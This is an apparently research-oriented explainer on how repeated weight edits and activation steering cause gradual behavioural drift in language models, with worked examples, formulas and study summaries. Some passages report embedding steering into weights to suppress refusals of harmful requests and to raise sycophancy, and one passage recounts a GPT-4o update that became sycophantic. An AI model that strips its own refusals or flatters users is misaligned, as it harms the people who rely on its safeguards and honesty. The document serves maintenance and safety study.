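# Gradual Behavioural Drift from Repeated Model Editing and Activation Steering

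## Background: weight edits, activation steering and what counts as drift

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers can keep changing it after training. Model editing rewrites a small part of the model's stored numbers, and activation steering adjusts the numbers the model computes while it runs. Each change usually has a narrow purpose, such as correcting one fact or making the tone more cautious. Behavioural drift is an unintended change in the model's behaviour that builds up over several of these interventions.

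### Weights, activations and the KV cache

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers with a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers (OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector equals the original plus everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They point out that whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The same should hold for whatever a developer adds from outside. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next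 token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats.

These vectors are called activations, and the model computes them anew for each text. The weights are the large matrices of numbers it uses in that computation. They are set during training and stay the same whatever the user types.

Each layer has two parts, one of which, the feed-forward part, processes each token separately and holds about two thirds of a typical model's weights, according to Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*. It applies the same weights to every token, so a changed feed-forward matrix is used on every token of every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the purpose of the change.

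The other part, attention, carries information between tokens. For each token it computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and the better a key matches, the more that token's value contributes to the current vector. *InfoFlow KV* (2026), a paper on long inputs, gives the usual formulas, in which a key is the token's activation at that layer multiplied by one weight matrix and a value is the same activation multiplied by another. A token never draws on later tokens, so its keys and values do not change as the text grows. The model therefore stores them in the KV cache and reuses them when it writes the next token. Because the cached keys and values are computed from activations, they also carry any effect a steering vector had already had on those activations.

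### What a weight edit does

A weight edit replaces a weight matrix W with

W' = W + ΔW,

where ΔW is a matrix of the same shape that holds the change. Suppose a company has raised the price of its Basic plan from 10 to 12 dollars, and its model still gives the old price. The most studied family of methods, known as locate-then-edit, treats a feed-forward matrix as a lookup table that turns a key vector into an output vector. (These keys are unrelated to the ones in attention.) The developer first finds a layer that has a strong influence on the answer. They run the prompt "The monthly price of the Basic plan is" and record the key k that reaches the matrix at the last token of the subject, here "plan". Next they search for an output vector u that would make the model continue with "12 dollars". The last step is to find a ΔW for which (W + ΔW)k equals u, or comes close to it, while the matrix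 goes on treating a sample of other keys almost as before. Linear algebra gives that ΔW in a single formula.

The sample of other keys represents everything else the model has learned, and "almost as before" allows some disturbance. The definition also covers other editing methods, which train a second network to produce ΔW or briefly fine-tune one layer under a limit on how far its weights may move.

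Corrections rarely arrive together. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, define sequential editing as a recursion in which each request updates the weights that the previous request left. After t edits the matrix is

W_t = W_0 + ΔW_1 + ΔW_2 + … + ΔW_t,

and the developer worked out each term after the first on a model that had already moved. Batch editing computes one ΔW for all requests at once, starting from the original W_0. That requires having all the requests in hand.

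### What activation steering does

Steering leaves W alone. At a chosen layer, while the model is running, the developer replaces the activation h with

h' = h + αv.

Here v is the steering vector, a direction in activation space, and α is the steering coefficient, which sets how strongly the developer adds v. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes the convention that a positive α moves the model toward the behaviour v represents and a negative α moves it away.

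The usual recipe for v needs pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest and in little else. To make the company's assistant readier to admit that it does not know something, a developer might write down a customer's question twice, once followed by "I don't know, let me check" and once by a confident guess. They run both versions through the model, record the activation at one layer for each, and subtract the second from the first. They do this for N questions and take the mean:

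v = (1/N) · Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ).

If activations had only two entries and three pairs gave the differences (2, 1), (3, 0) and (1, −1), the mean difference would be (2, 0). The second entry averages out because it varies from question to question, while the first remains because it is positive every time. With α = 0.5, the developer would add (1, 0) to each activation. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that adding the mean difference brings the negative examples closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. This holds only on average, so the vector may fit a particular prompt badly.

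Later layers and later tokens compute their activations from the steered ones, so a small change at one layer can alter a whole reply. Developers can also apply several vectors at once by adding them: h' = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built a steering framework, EasySteer, that supports this, and they stress that steering leaves the weights unchanged. Once the developer switches the steering off, a new conversation starts from the same W as before. A conversation already under way keeps its KV cache and the text written so far, so developers would need to check whether it fully returns to its unsteered behaviour.

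### Why developers intervene again and again

Facts change and retraining a model is expensive, so researchers edit the model instead. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, argue that editing is useful in practice only if one model can take many edits, ideally thousands or hundreds of thousands. Researchers had mostly tested one edit at a time, checking whether the model outputs the new fact (reliability), whether it still does when the prompt is rephrased (generalization) and whether its answers about unrelated facts stay the same (locality).

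Deployed models also need repairs to their behaviour. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) note in *Patching LLMs Like Software* that vendors typically release major versions once or twice a year, and that customers live with known safety flaws in between. They propose placing a short learned prefix before the user's input, which is neither a weight edit nor steering in the sense above but meets the same need for repairs between releases. Rajbahadur, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance*, describe a company that maintains a deployed model by making small changes to its training data. The company releases a patch meant to improve programming only if scores rise on two programming benchmarks and fall by no more than one point on two mathematics tests.

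Researchers also use steering to try to keep a model's persona steady. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) identifies a direction in activation space that tracks how far a model is behaving as its usual assistant character. Its method, activation capping, checks the activation's component along that direction at every token and, when the component drops below a threshold, adds just enough of the direction to bring it back to the threshold. The steering coefficient therefore depends on the activation, and the model may be steered this way thousands of times in a long conversation.

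### Twenty changes to a support assistant

In a hypothetical example, the company with the Basic plan runs a customer support assistant, and its developers make twenty changes over several months. These include corrected prices, a new refund rule, and a steering vector that is left on permanently to make the tone friendlier. Each change passes its own test, so the assistant gives the new price correctly and its tone is friendlier.

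Some customer questions have no answer in the company's documentation, and for those the right reply is that the assistant does not know. At the start it replies that way 90% of the time. Each of the twenty changes lowers the figure by one percentage point. (Treat these as true rates. A real team would have only estimates from a finite set of prompts.)

| Version | Admits it does not know | Change from previous version | Change from version 0 |
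|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | – | – |
| 1 | 89% | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 88% | −1 | −2 |
| 10 | 80% | −1 | −10 |
| 20 | 70% | −1 | −20 |

By version 20, the assistant fails to admit ignorance on 30% of the unanswerable questions, three times the original share. None of the twenty tests covered this. A team that measured it every time might still have approved all twenty changes if it compared each version only with the one just before. It would only have needed a tolerance of one point per change, like the one at the company that Rajbahadur and colleagues describe.

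The corrected price is an *intended effect*. The one-point fall after a single change is a *side effect*, an unintended change in behaviour caused by one intervention. The twenty-point fall is *drift*. To detect it, the developers need a *baseline*, a saved copy of version 0 and a record of how it behaved on the test prompts. An *evaluation cycle* is one round of intervening and then running the same behavioural tests. The intervention in each cycle can be a single change or a fixed batch, as long as the team doesn't switch between the two partway through. The example has twenty cycles of one change each.

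*Collapse*, unlike drift, is an abrupt loss of a model's general ability, as would happen if the twenty-first change left the assistant replying to everything with gibberish. Gupta and colleagues draw a similar distinction for edited models between gradual forgetting, a progressive loss over many edits, and catastrophic forgetting, which a single "disabling edit" can cause. Drift is a little broader than their gradual forgetting because it need not involve a loss of ability. An assistant that refuses more often, or flatters more, has also drifted. Collapse is also hard to overlook, but drift can be easy to miss, since version 20 in the example writes fluent, friendly replies with the right prices.

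If s_t is the score at version t, the side effect of change t on a behaviour it was not meant to touch is s_t − s_(t−1). The drift so far is s_t − s_0, the sum of all the steps. Every step in the example is −1, but real steps can vary. Steps of +1 and −1 may cancel, and a change may do more harm as the seventh in a row than it would have done alone on a fresh copy of version 0. *KLOD* (2026), a paper on a method for more local edits, raises the possibility that small unintended shifts in a model's output probabilities accumulate over many edits. The table's arithmetic is not evidence for this hypothesis, which has to be tested on each model.

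Measured drift depends on which versions are compared as well as on the score used. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, defines drift between two consecutive versions as the share of requests whose outcome changes, for instance from abstaining to answering. This works well for finding replies that need review. Adding up these shares over twenty updates, however, gives only an upper bound on the share of requests whose outcome differs between version 0 and version 20. The actual share can be far lower, since a later change may undo an earlier one, and measuring it requires comparing version 20 directly with version 0.

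Other authors use "drift" differently. Lu and colleagues' "persona drift" happens within a conversation, without any intervention, when a user's messages draw the model out of its usual character. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses "baseline behavioural drift" for the variation between runs of an unchanged model on identical prompts. This report treats that variation as noise, which can be mistaken for drift. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, therefore begins with a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model and should find no difference. His "disposition drift" means any change in a model's stable tendencies, so one round of fine-tuning is enough to produce it.

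Something close to the invented case happened on a large scale in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its early assessment, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may together have caused the increase. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy. Unlike the invented case, this one involved training changes combined into a single update, not a long series of edits or steering vectors. It still shows that individually approved changes can add up to a behaviour nobody wanted, and that a team can miss it if they have no test for it.

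Anyone maintaining an edited or steered model therefore has to answer three questions. Does the change accumulate from one intervention to the next, or do the side effects fade and cancel out? How large is the change, measured against the baseline and in proportion to the amount of intervention (the ratio that Lipschitz constants bound)? How certain is the answer, given that every score comes from a finite number of prompts and even an unchanged model varies from run to run?

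## First step: find out whether steering leaves anything behind

Steering can cause drift from one session to the next only if something remains after the steering stops. A weight edit persists because the edited matrix stays in place until someone replaces it. Whether activation steering leaves anything behind depends on how the developers run the model and what they do with its output.

By default, steering leaves nothing behind. It doesn't change the weights, so a new conversation started after the developer removes the steering vector begins from the baseline, whether the vector was on for one reply or for a year. Steering can still have lasting effects in four ways.

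| Route | What carries the effect | Does it reach a fresh session? |
|---|---|---|
| Text already written | Steered replies earlier in the conversation | Only if someone copies them into it |
| KV cache | Keys and values computed from steered activations | Only if the server shares caches between conversations |
| Training data | Weights trained later on steered replies | Yes |
| Embedded steering | A weight edit that imitates the vector | Yes |

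The two "only if" entries are worth checking because a session that looks new can still carry over effects of earlier steering. Some serving systems store the KV cache of a common opening, such as a system prompt, and reuse it for every conversation that starts with the same text. If the system filled that cache while steering was on and looks it up by text alone, new conversations will start from steered keys and values. An assistant with a memory feature can also carry over effects through text, by pasting a summary of old steered conversations into a new one.

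### Inside a single forward pass

A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it produces one token. Steering might put the model into a different internal state early in the pass, which the later layers would then maintain without the vector. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this by adding a vector at its usual layer and subtracting the same vector at a later one. The subtraction doesn't remove what the layers in between have computed from the vector, so if those layers had already produced the new state, the effect on the answer should survive.

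The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four word tasks, including putting verbs into the past tense and translating English words into Spanish. Seven vectors per model had a clear initial effect, and in all fourteen cases the task-specific effect vanished unless the removal came late in the network. The earliest layer at which much of the effect survived ranged from 22 to 24 of Qwen's 28 layers and from 18 to 25 of Llama's 32. By that depth, matched comparison vectors also shifted the answer, so even the late survival is poor evidence of a self-sustaining state.

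This fits the picture of the residual stream as a running sum. The later layers respond to the vector as long as it is in the sum and stop when it is removed. Shih and colleagues don't establish how the later layers use the vector.

The test covers the computation of an answer at one point in the text, but not what happens in later turns, when the model works from the tokens it has written and the keys and values it has cached. Another experiment by Shih and colleagues indicates how much these can affect later computation. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a puzzle in which it applies a series of moves and writes down the current state after each one. They then changed the activation at one of these written states to encode a different state, without changing the written text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model computed its next step from the altered state 80% and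 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind.

They also let the model write the record itself. In the second version, it followed the altered path in about 86% of cases at each of the next three states without any further change to its activations, probably because it had written down the consequences of the edit and continued from there. This model was trained to keep and use such a record, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary chat. But it shows that an intervention on a single token can have lasting effects later in the text.

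### How text and cache carry an effect into later turns

A model tends to continue in the manner of the text in its context, whoever or whatever produced that text. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured this without any steering. They asked three open-weight models series of related questions and recorded whether each reply showed a given behaviour: refusal, sycophancy or hallucination (they counted any wrong answer as a hallucination). They then estimated the probability that a model showing the behaviour in one turn shows it again in the next, and the probability that a model not showing it in one turn doesn't show it in the next. The two probabilities add up to 1 if the previous turn makes no difference.

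Across six datasets the average sum was 1.31. Refusal persisted most. On one set of harmful requests, a model that had just refused refused again 89% of the time, and one that had just complied complied again 70% of the time. Hallucination barely carried over, with sums of 1.12 and 1.13. Some of the persistence may come from the questions rather than the model's earlier behaviour, since neighbouring questions in these conversations were similar and a model that refuses one may well refuse the next for the same reason. The carry-over was weaker when Simhi and colleagues shuffled the topics, which fits either explanation.

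Their model also gives a rough idea of how quickly such an effect should fade. In a two-state chain, each further turn multiplies one turn's influence by the excess over 1. At 0.31, about a tenth of the influence is left after two turns and 3% after three. At 0.59, the value for the refusal example, it takes five turns to fall below a tenth. This assumes that only the latest reply matters. If earlier replies matter too, the behaviour could last longer in a conversation with fifteen steered replies.

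A model doesn't always continue the way its steered text began, though. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues steered models off-topic and found that Llama-3.3-70B recovered mid-answer in 3.8% of cases, while the steering was still on. The smaller models they tried recovered in under 1% of cases.

The KV cache is a second record of the conversation, less visible than the text. Suppose the developer adds the vector right after layer 15. The keys and values in layers 1 to 15 depend only on the text, so they are the same as they would be without steering. From layer 16 on, the model computes keys and values from steered activations and stores them. These stay in the cache after the developer switches the vector off, and every new token still attends to them. The developer can remove them by discarding the cache and running the same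 text through the unsteered model, which means processing the whole conversation again.

### Twenty or thirty turns with the steering left on

Published multi-turn experiments mostly test whether steering keeps working over a long conversation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) reports 20-turn conversations in which Qwen3-8B was supposed to keep bringing in a concept, such as islands or pharmaceutical regulation. Each method was tested in 30 conversations, each with a fixed series of follow-up questions and a KV cache that persisted throughout. A second language model judged whether each reply expressed the concept at least somewhat and was at least somewhat fluent.

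The table gives the percentage of replies that passed, averaged over the first three and the last three turns. Contrastive activation addition is the mean-difference method described in the background section. The contrastive covariance method also starts from a mean difference but filters out directions that the concept shares with other concepts.

| Method | On-concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
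| Contrastive covariance subspaces | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

Steering and prompting degraded in different ways, which the "both" column does not show. With the system prompt, the concept faded over the conversation but the replies stayed fluent. Contrastive activation addition kept the concept steady, but the model lost fluency and fell into repetition loops. Unsteered conversations of the same length stayed fluent to the end, so length alone does not explain the loss. The researchers chose the steering strength based on first-turn results. A strength that passes a one-turn test can evidently do much more damage by turn 20, even though the coefficient never changes.

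Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, saw a milder version of this in Llama-3.3-70B. They used a system prompt to instruct the model to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back toward honesty or compassion while an unsteered copy played the user. They ran 20 five-turn honesty scenarios and 40 ten-turn compassion conversations. Uniform steering, which adds the same vector at every token, restored the desired trait but produced the most repetition, both in whole sentences and in four-word sequences reused from earlier turns. Coherence also declined under uniform steering in the ten-turn conversations. Methods that steer only the tokens that seem to need it produced less repetition. Unsteered conversations also grew more repetitive because there was more earlier text to repeat, so a rising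 repetition score alone does not prove that steering caused the increase.

Steering doesn't clearly outlast prompting either. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, gave models an occupation, such as corporate lawyer or cashier, and had a judge score every reply from 0 to 3 for how well it fitted the role. Each condition had 18 conversations of 30 turns. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average score under steering fell from 2.42 in the first five turns to 2.32 in the last five. Under a role prompt it fell from 2.37 to 2.19. The difference in the rates of decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.071), though 18 conversations could easily be too few to detect a modest difference. On Llama-3.1-8B the steered role declined more slowly (p = 0.049), but it was much weaker to begin with. At the first turn, 11% of the steered replies were fully in role,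 compared with 44% of the prompted ones.

One of their extra conditions concerns the KV cache. In ordinary steering, their code added the vector only while the model was writing a new reply and processed the earlier conversation unsteered. In the "kept history" condition, the model instead reused the cache built up while it was being steered. The two conditions declined at similar rates (p = 0.66 on Qwen and 0.33 on Llama), which suggests that the cache adds little on top of the text. However, in turns 21 to 30 on Qwen, 23% of the kept-history replies reached the length limit, against 9% under ordinary steering, which hints that the cache may add something. On Llama both figures were 3%.

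The steering vector was still on for each new reply in both conditions, and in the other two experiments as well, so none of the three measures what remains after steering stops. A strong effect from active steering could hide a weak leftover one.

### Steering that reaches the weights

Text and cache disappear with the conversation. But if a team fine-tunes the next version of its assistant on logged replies, steered behaviour can enter the weights without anyone intending it. This could easily happen with the support assistant that has the friendlier tone. If the vector has been on permanently for months, it has influenced every reply logged in that time, including any side effect on how often the assistant admits ignorance. A team that trains on those logs and then switches the vector off should not expect the assistant to return to its old baseline.

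How much would transfer is unclear. In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) list as a known hazard of fine-tuning that a model can pick up hidden traits from training data that seem unrelated to those traits. Filtering out the conspicuous replies may therefore not be enough, though this hazard isn't a measurement on steered outputs.

Developers can also write steering into the weights on purpose, which saves them from running extra code with the model. Adding a fixed vector αv doesn't translate directly, because the output of a weight matrix scales with its input and the added vector does not. Removing or amplifying a direction does translate. If d is a direction of length 1, the edit

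W' = W − a · d dᵀW

takes away a fraction a of whatever the matrix W writes along d. With a = 1 it can no longer write anything in that direction, and with a plus sign instead of the minus it writes more.

*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to embed an additive vector approximately. The edit makes the matrix shift its output along the steering direction by an amount that depends on the input, with the right sign for the average input. On Llama 3.1, it raised a sycophancy score from 4 to 95 out of 100, while ordinary steering reached 64. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 77% to 75%. Embedded steering of either kind is a weight edit, so it adds to the total change in W like any other edit.

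One might hope that later training would wash such an edit out, or fear that it would. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested this on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They embedded one edit that suppressed refusals and another that shortened replies, and then fine-tuned all the weights in two ways. One was supervised training on example answers, of which roughly 0.1% were refusals. The other was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores the replies. The averages over the five models were:

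| | Original | With edit | After supervised training | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief replies (tokens) | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

Supervised training restored most of the refusals. In one model, SOLAR-10.7B, the refusal rate recovered fully, rising from 4% to 62% against an original 60%. To see whether the training had undone the edit itself, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the edited matrices wrote along d before the edit, after it and after the training. The average recovery was 0.4%, where 0% means the edit is intact and 100% means the original strength is back. No run reached 2%, even where the behaviour had reverted. The refusals apparently came from some other mechanism, which Glass and colleagues didn't identify.

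A maintainer who finds the edit in the weights can't assume that the behaviour is still in force. Nor does a behaviour score that has returned to its old level mean that the model is back in its original state, since its weights now hold the edit plus whatever compensates for it. Results also varied a lot between models, and the two kinds of training used different data, so the table doesn't show that RLHF weakens embedded steering less in general.

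### A control experiment for a particular model

A team can find out which of these routes matters for its own model. It runs a conversation of, say, fifteen turns with the steering on, using a fixed script for the user's messages. Then it switches the steering off and continues in three ways:

- **(a)** with the cached activations (the keys and values stored while steering was on);
- **(b)** with the same text, re-encoded by the unsteered model into a new cache;
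- **(c)** in a fresh session, without the earlier conversation.

The team asks the same test questions in each branch. It should return to the same saved point before every question so that one answer can't influence the next.

Branches (a) and (b) contain identical text, so any difference between them comes from the KV cache. The difference between (b) and (c) combines the effect of this particular text with the ordinary effect of having any long conversation in context. To separate these, the team needs one more run with the same user script and no steering at any point. Branch (c) should match the recorded baseline. If it doesn't, the weights or the serving system has changed.

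Suppose the support assistant originally admits ignorance on 90% of unanswerable questions and the team gets 78% in (a), 81% in (b), 90% in (c) and 88% after the never-steered conversation. These numbers are invented, but they show how the twelve-point drop in (a) breaks down:

| Comparison | Difference | Route it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| (a) minus (b) | −3 | KV cache |
| (b) minus never-steered conversation | −7 | Text already written |
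| Never-steered conversation minus (c) | −2 | None (ordinary effect of a long conversation) |
| (c) minus recorded baseline | 0 | Training data, embedded steering or a leak in the serving system |

Here, re-encoding the conversation when steering is switched off would recover only three points, so the team would do better to start a new session or drop the steered replies from the context. Continuing each branch for several more turns would show whether the remaining gap closes by itself.

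Technical mistakes can produce a false result. For (b), the team should pass on the original tokens rather than the text, because tokenizing the text again can give a slightly different sequence. The team can then compare the caches of (a) and (b), which should match up to the layer where the vector was added, except for rounding. If they don't, the two branches differ in something other than steering. Running the same comparison on the never-steered conversation shows how large a difference rounding alone can produce.

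When (c) doesn't match the baseline, the quickest way to narrow down the cause is to compare the current weight files with the saved version. If they are identical, neither training nor an embedded edit can be responsible. The remaining possibilities are noise, changed settings, steering code that is still running, a shared cache or a memory feature.

None of the studies described here switched steering on and off many times and tested a fresh session after each cycle. If the weights and prompt stay the same and nothing carries over, the twentieth fresh session is the same computation as the first, so the scores should vary around the baseline without a trend. Running twenty such cycles would therefore mainly test the system around the model. A steady trend would mean that something is carrying over between sessions.

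## How successive weight edits build on one another

Weight edits persist from one session to the next, and so do their side effects. Over many edits, these could cancel out, add up at a steady rate as in the support assistant example, or compound. They could compound because a developer works out each edit on a model that earlier edits have already changed, so a distorted model might require larger edits, which would distort it further. This does happen with some of the best-known editing methods, which eventually ruin the model, but newer methods have made hundreds of thousands of edits without this happening.

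### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact

Most research on sequential editing starts from ROME and MEMIT, two locate-then-edit methods from 2022. Both change the last matrix, W, in the feed-forward part of a layer. By that point the layer has turned the token's activation into a longer vector, the key k. The matrix turns the key into a value u = Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. (Like the keys, these values have nothing to do with the ones in attention.)

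ROME follows the procedure from the Basic plan example in the background section. The developer records the key k for the subject and computes its current value, u_old = Wk. Gradient descent then finds a correction to u_old that makes "12 dollars" a likely continuation, even when other text comes before the prompt. The corrected vector is u_new. Finally, the developer changes W so that it maps k to exactly u_new while changing its output for other keys as little as possible on average.

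Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, give the formula for the last step:

ΔW = (u_new − u_old) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Here C is the average of kkᵀ over the keys from a large sample of text, so it shows which directions keys commonly take. ΔW is a rank-one matrix (a column multiplied by a row), so it can move outputs only along the line of u_new − u_old. For any key k′, the output moves by (k′ᵀC⁻¹k)/(kᵀC⁻¹k) times that difference. This fraction is 1 for k itself and 0 for a key that doesn't overlap with k at all, but most keys overlap with k a little.

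For example, let C be the identity matrix, so that overlap is the ordinary dot product, and let W start as the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. If an edit must map the key (2, 0) to the value (2, 2), the formula gives a matrix with the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The key (0, 3) has no overlap with (2, 0) and still produces (0, 3). The key (1, 1) does overlap with it and now produces (1, 2), even though the edit did not target that key.

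Suppose the next edit has to turn (1, 1) into (3, 2). The new matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and it damages the earlier edit by turning its key (2, 0) into (4, 2) instead of (2, 2). The formula doesn't prevent this, because C describes a general sample of text and doesn't specifically protect facts the developer has just written.

MEMIT replaces ROME's exact requirement with a compromise. It chooses the new matrix W′ that minimizes

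λ · Σ ‖W′k₀ − Wk₀‖² + Σ ‖W′k − u_new‖²,

where the left-hand sum runs over sample keys k₀ whose outputs should stay the same, the right-hand sum runs over the facts to be written, and λ sets the balance. This lets MEMIT write many facts at once, and it spreads the change over several layers. For a single fact in a single layer, the solution is ROME's update multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, so the output moves only part of the way to u_new. AlphaEdit, a later method, adds a projection that restricts the update to directions the preserved keys hardly use.

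### Why the edited matrix can grow exponentially

The squared norm of a matrix, ‖W‖², is the sum of the squares of its entries. In the tiny example it rises from 2 to 3 with one edit and to 7 with the next. Liu and colleagues prove that, when C is the identity matrix, edit number n changes it by a simple amount:

‖W_n‖² = ‖W_(n−1)‖² + (‖u_new‖² − ‖u_old‖²) / ‖k‖².

They derive this by expanding the square, but it also has a geometric explanation. Any matrix splits into a part that responds only to the direction of k and a part that ignores that direction, and the squared norms of the two parts add up to that of the whole matrix, as in Pythagoras' theorem. The part that responds to k has squared norm ‖u_old‖²/‖k‖². The edit replaces it with a part whose squared norm is ‖u_new‖²/‖k‖² and leaves the other part unchanged. For the later edit in the example, the squared lengths are 13 for the new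 value, 5 for the old one and 2 for the key, and (13 − 5)/2 is indeed 4. With any other C, the same equation holds after a fixed rescaling of W and k.

Whether the matrix grows depends on the new values that gradient descent finds, since an edit shrinks the matrix when its new value is shorter than the old one. Liu and colleagues measured old and new values at several points in a long sequence of edits. The average squared length of both rose roughly linearly with ‖W‖², more steeply for new values. Keys stayed about the same length throughout.

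If s_new and s_old are the slopes of the two lines and K is the average of 1/‖k‖², substituting them into the recursion gives

‖W_n‖² ≈ R · ‖W_(n−1)‖² + constant, with R = 1 + K(s_new − s_old).

Since s_new is larger than s_old, R is greater than 1, and the squared norm grows exponentially. A larger matrix produces longer old values, the search for new values starts from these and ends at even longer ones, and writing them enlarges the matrix again. The recursion is a theorem, but the linear relationships are observations on particular models, so exponential growth is a prediction for the range in which they hold. The prediction fits the results of MEMIT on Llama3-8B and GPT-J, where the logarithm of the norm rose almost linearly with the number of edits.

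The table shows the matrix's size as a multiple of its original size, supposing each edit raises the squared norm by 0.1%. This rate is invented, and the calculation leaves out the constant.

| Edits | Squared norm | Norm | Squared norm if growth were linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 500 | 1.65 | 1.28 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 148 | 12.2 | 6 |

At this rate, a team that makes twenty edits doesn't need to worry about the feedback loop. Even after 500 edits, compound growth is hard to tell from linear growth, so a good result at that point is weak evidence of how the model will behave after 5,000.

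### Gradual forgetting and disabling edits

Researchers had noticed the damage before anyone explained it this way. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues made up to 1,000 ROME edits in a row on two older models, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They used four random sets of false statements and never edited the same subject twice, so no edit contradicted an earlier one. Along the way, they tested whether earlier edits still worked and how well the model did on four language tasks, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

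For a long time almost every new edit succeeded, and a developer who tested only the latest one would have seen nothing wrong. But the model was slowly forgetting earlier edits, getting worse at the language tasks and making more mistakes about related subjects. Then, after 100 to 1,000 edits, it lost nearly everything at once, including the ability to take new edits. The distance between the edited weights and the original ones also rose slowly and then jumped.

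A single edit caused each jump. On average, these disabling edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones (3.3 × 10⁻⁴ against 8.2 × 10⁻⁷, measured as distance divided by the number of neurons in the layer). When Gupta and colleagues applied each disabling edit on its own to a fresh copy of the model, it did the same damage. So the sudden break under ROME was not caused by edits accumulating, even though it came after hundreds of them.

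A longer sequence of edits is more likely to include a disabling one. If one edit in 500 were disabling (again an invented figure), the risk of making at least one disabling edit would be 4% over 20 edits and about 86% over 1,000. The experiments used the default implementation of ROME, so a flaw in that code could also be responsible.

With MEMIT, by contrast, GPT-J collapsed after about 1,400 edits, and the edit that triggered the collapse did no such harm when it was applied first, so the earlier edits must have contributed. MEMIT also caused the model to forget only about a third as many earlier edits as ROME did. However, GPT2-XL edited with MEMIT lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before its sudden collapse. Fine-tuning one layer, with a limit on how far the weights could move, caused a lot of gradual forgetting but no sudden collapse.

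A maintainer whose model breaks at edit 500 can repeat this test by applying edit 500 alone to the saved baseline. If the baseline breaks too, the maintainer should drop that edit and can keep the other 499. If it doesn't, the problem comes from the sequence of edits, and removing the last one may only postpone the next failure.

### How far the weights and activations move

In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B in batches of 100, changing one matrix in each of layers 4 to 8. The norms of these matrices grew to more than 10 times their original values under MEMIT and roughly doubled under AlphaEdit.

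The squared norm therefore grew by a factor of more than 100 with MEMIT and about 4 with AlphaEdit. If the growth was exponential throughout, the average rates were at least 0.046% per edit for MEMIT and about 0.014% for AlphaEdit. A small difference per edit can leave the matrix in a very different state after 10,000 edits.

Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. A matrix with ten times the norm tends to add much longer vectors, which outweigh the other layers' contributions. This effect, called "importance hacking" in the 2025 paper, helps an edit succeed because the edited layer can override the answer the rest of the model would have produced, but the model's general abilities depend on those other contributions.

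The same paper found that the editing methods also strengthen each new fact more than necessary. Llama3-8B assigned an average probability of 0.49 to facts it had learned in training and 0.77 to facts written by MEMIT. Stopping the search for u_new as soon as the new answer became the most likely one left the model less damaged after 10,000 edits. Some of the accumulated damage therefore comes from overshooting on each fact rather than from the number of facts.

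The norm only partly measures drift. If it has doubled, the distance between the edited matrix and the original is at least the original norm. But a matrix can also change completely while its norm stays the same, much as a vector can rotate without getting longer. A team that logs the norm should therefore also log the distance from the original matrix.

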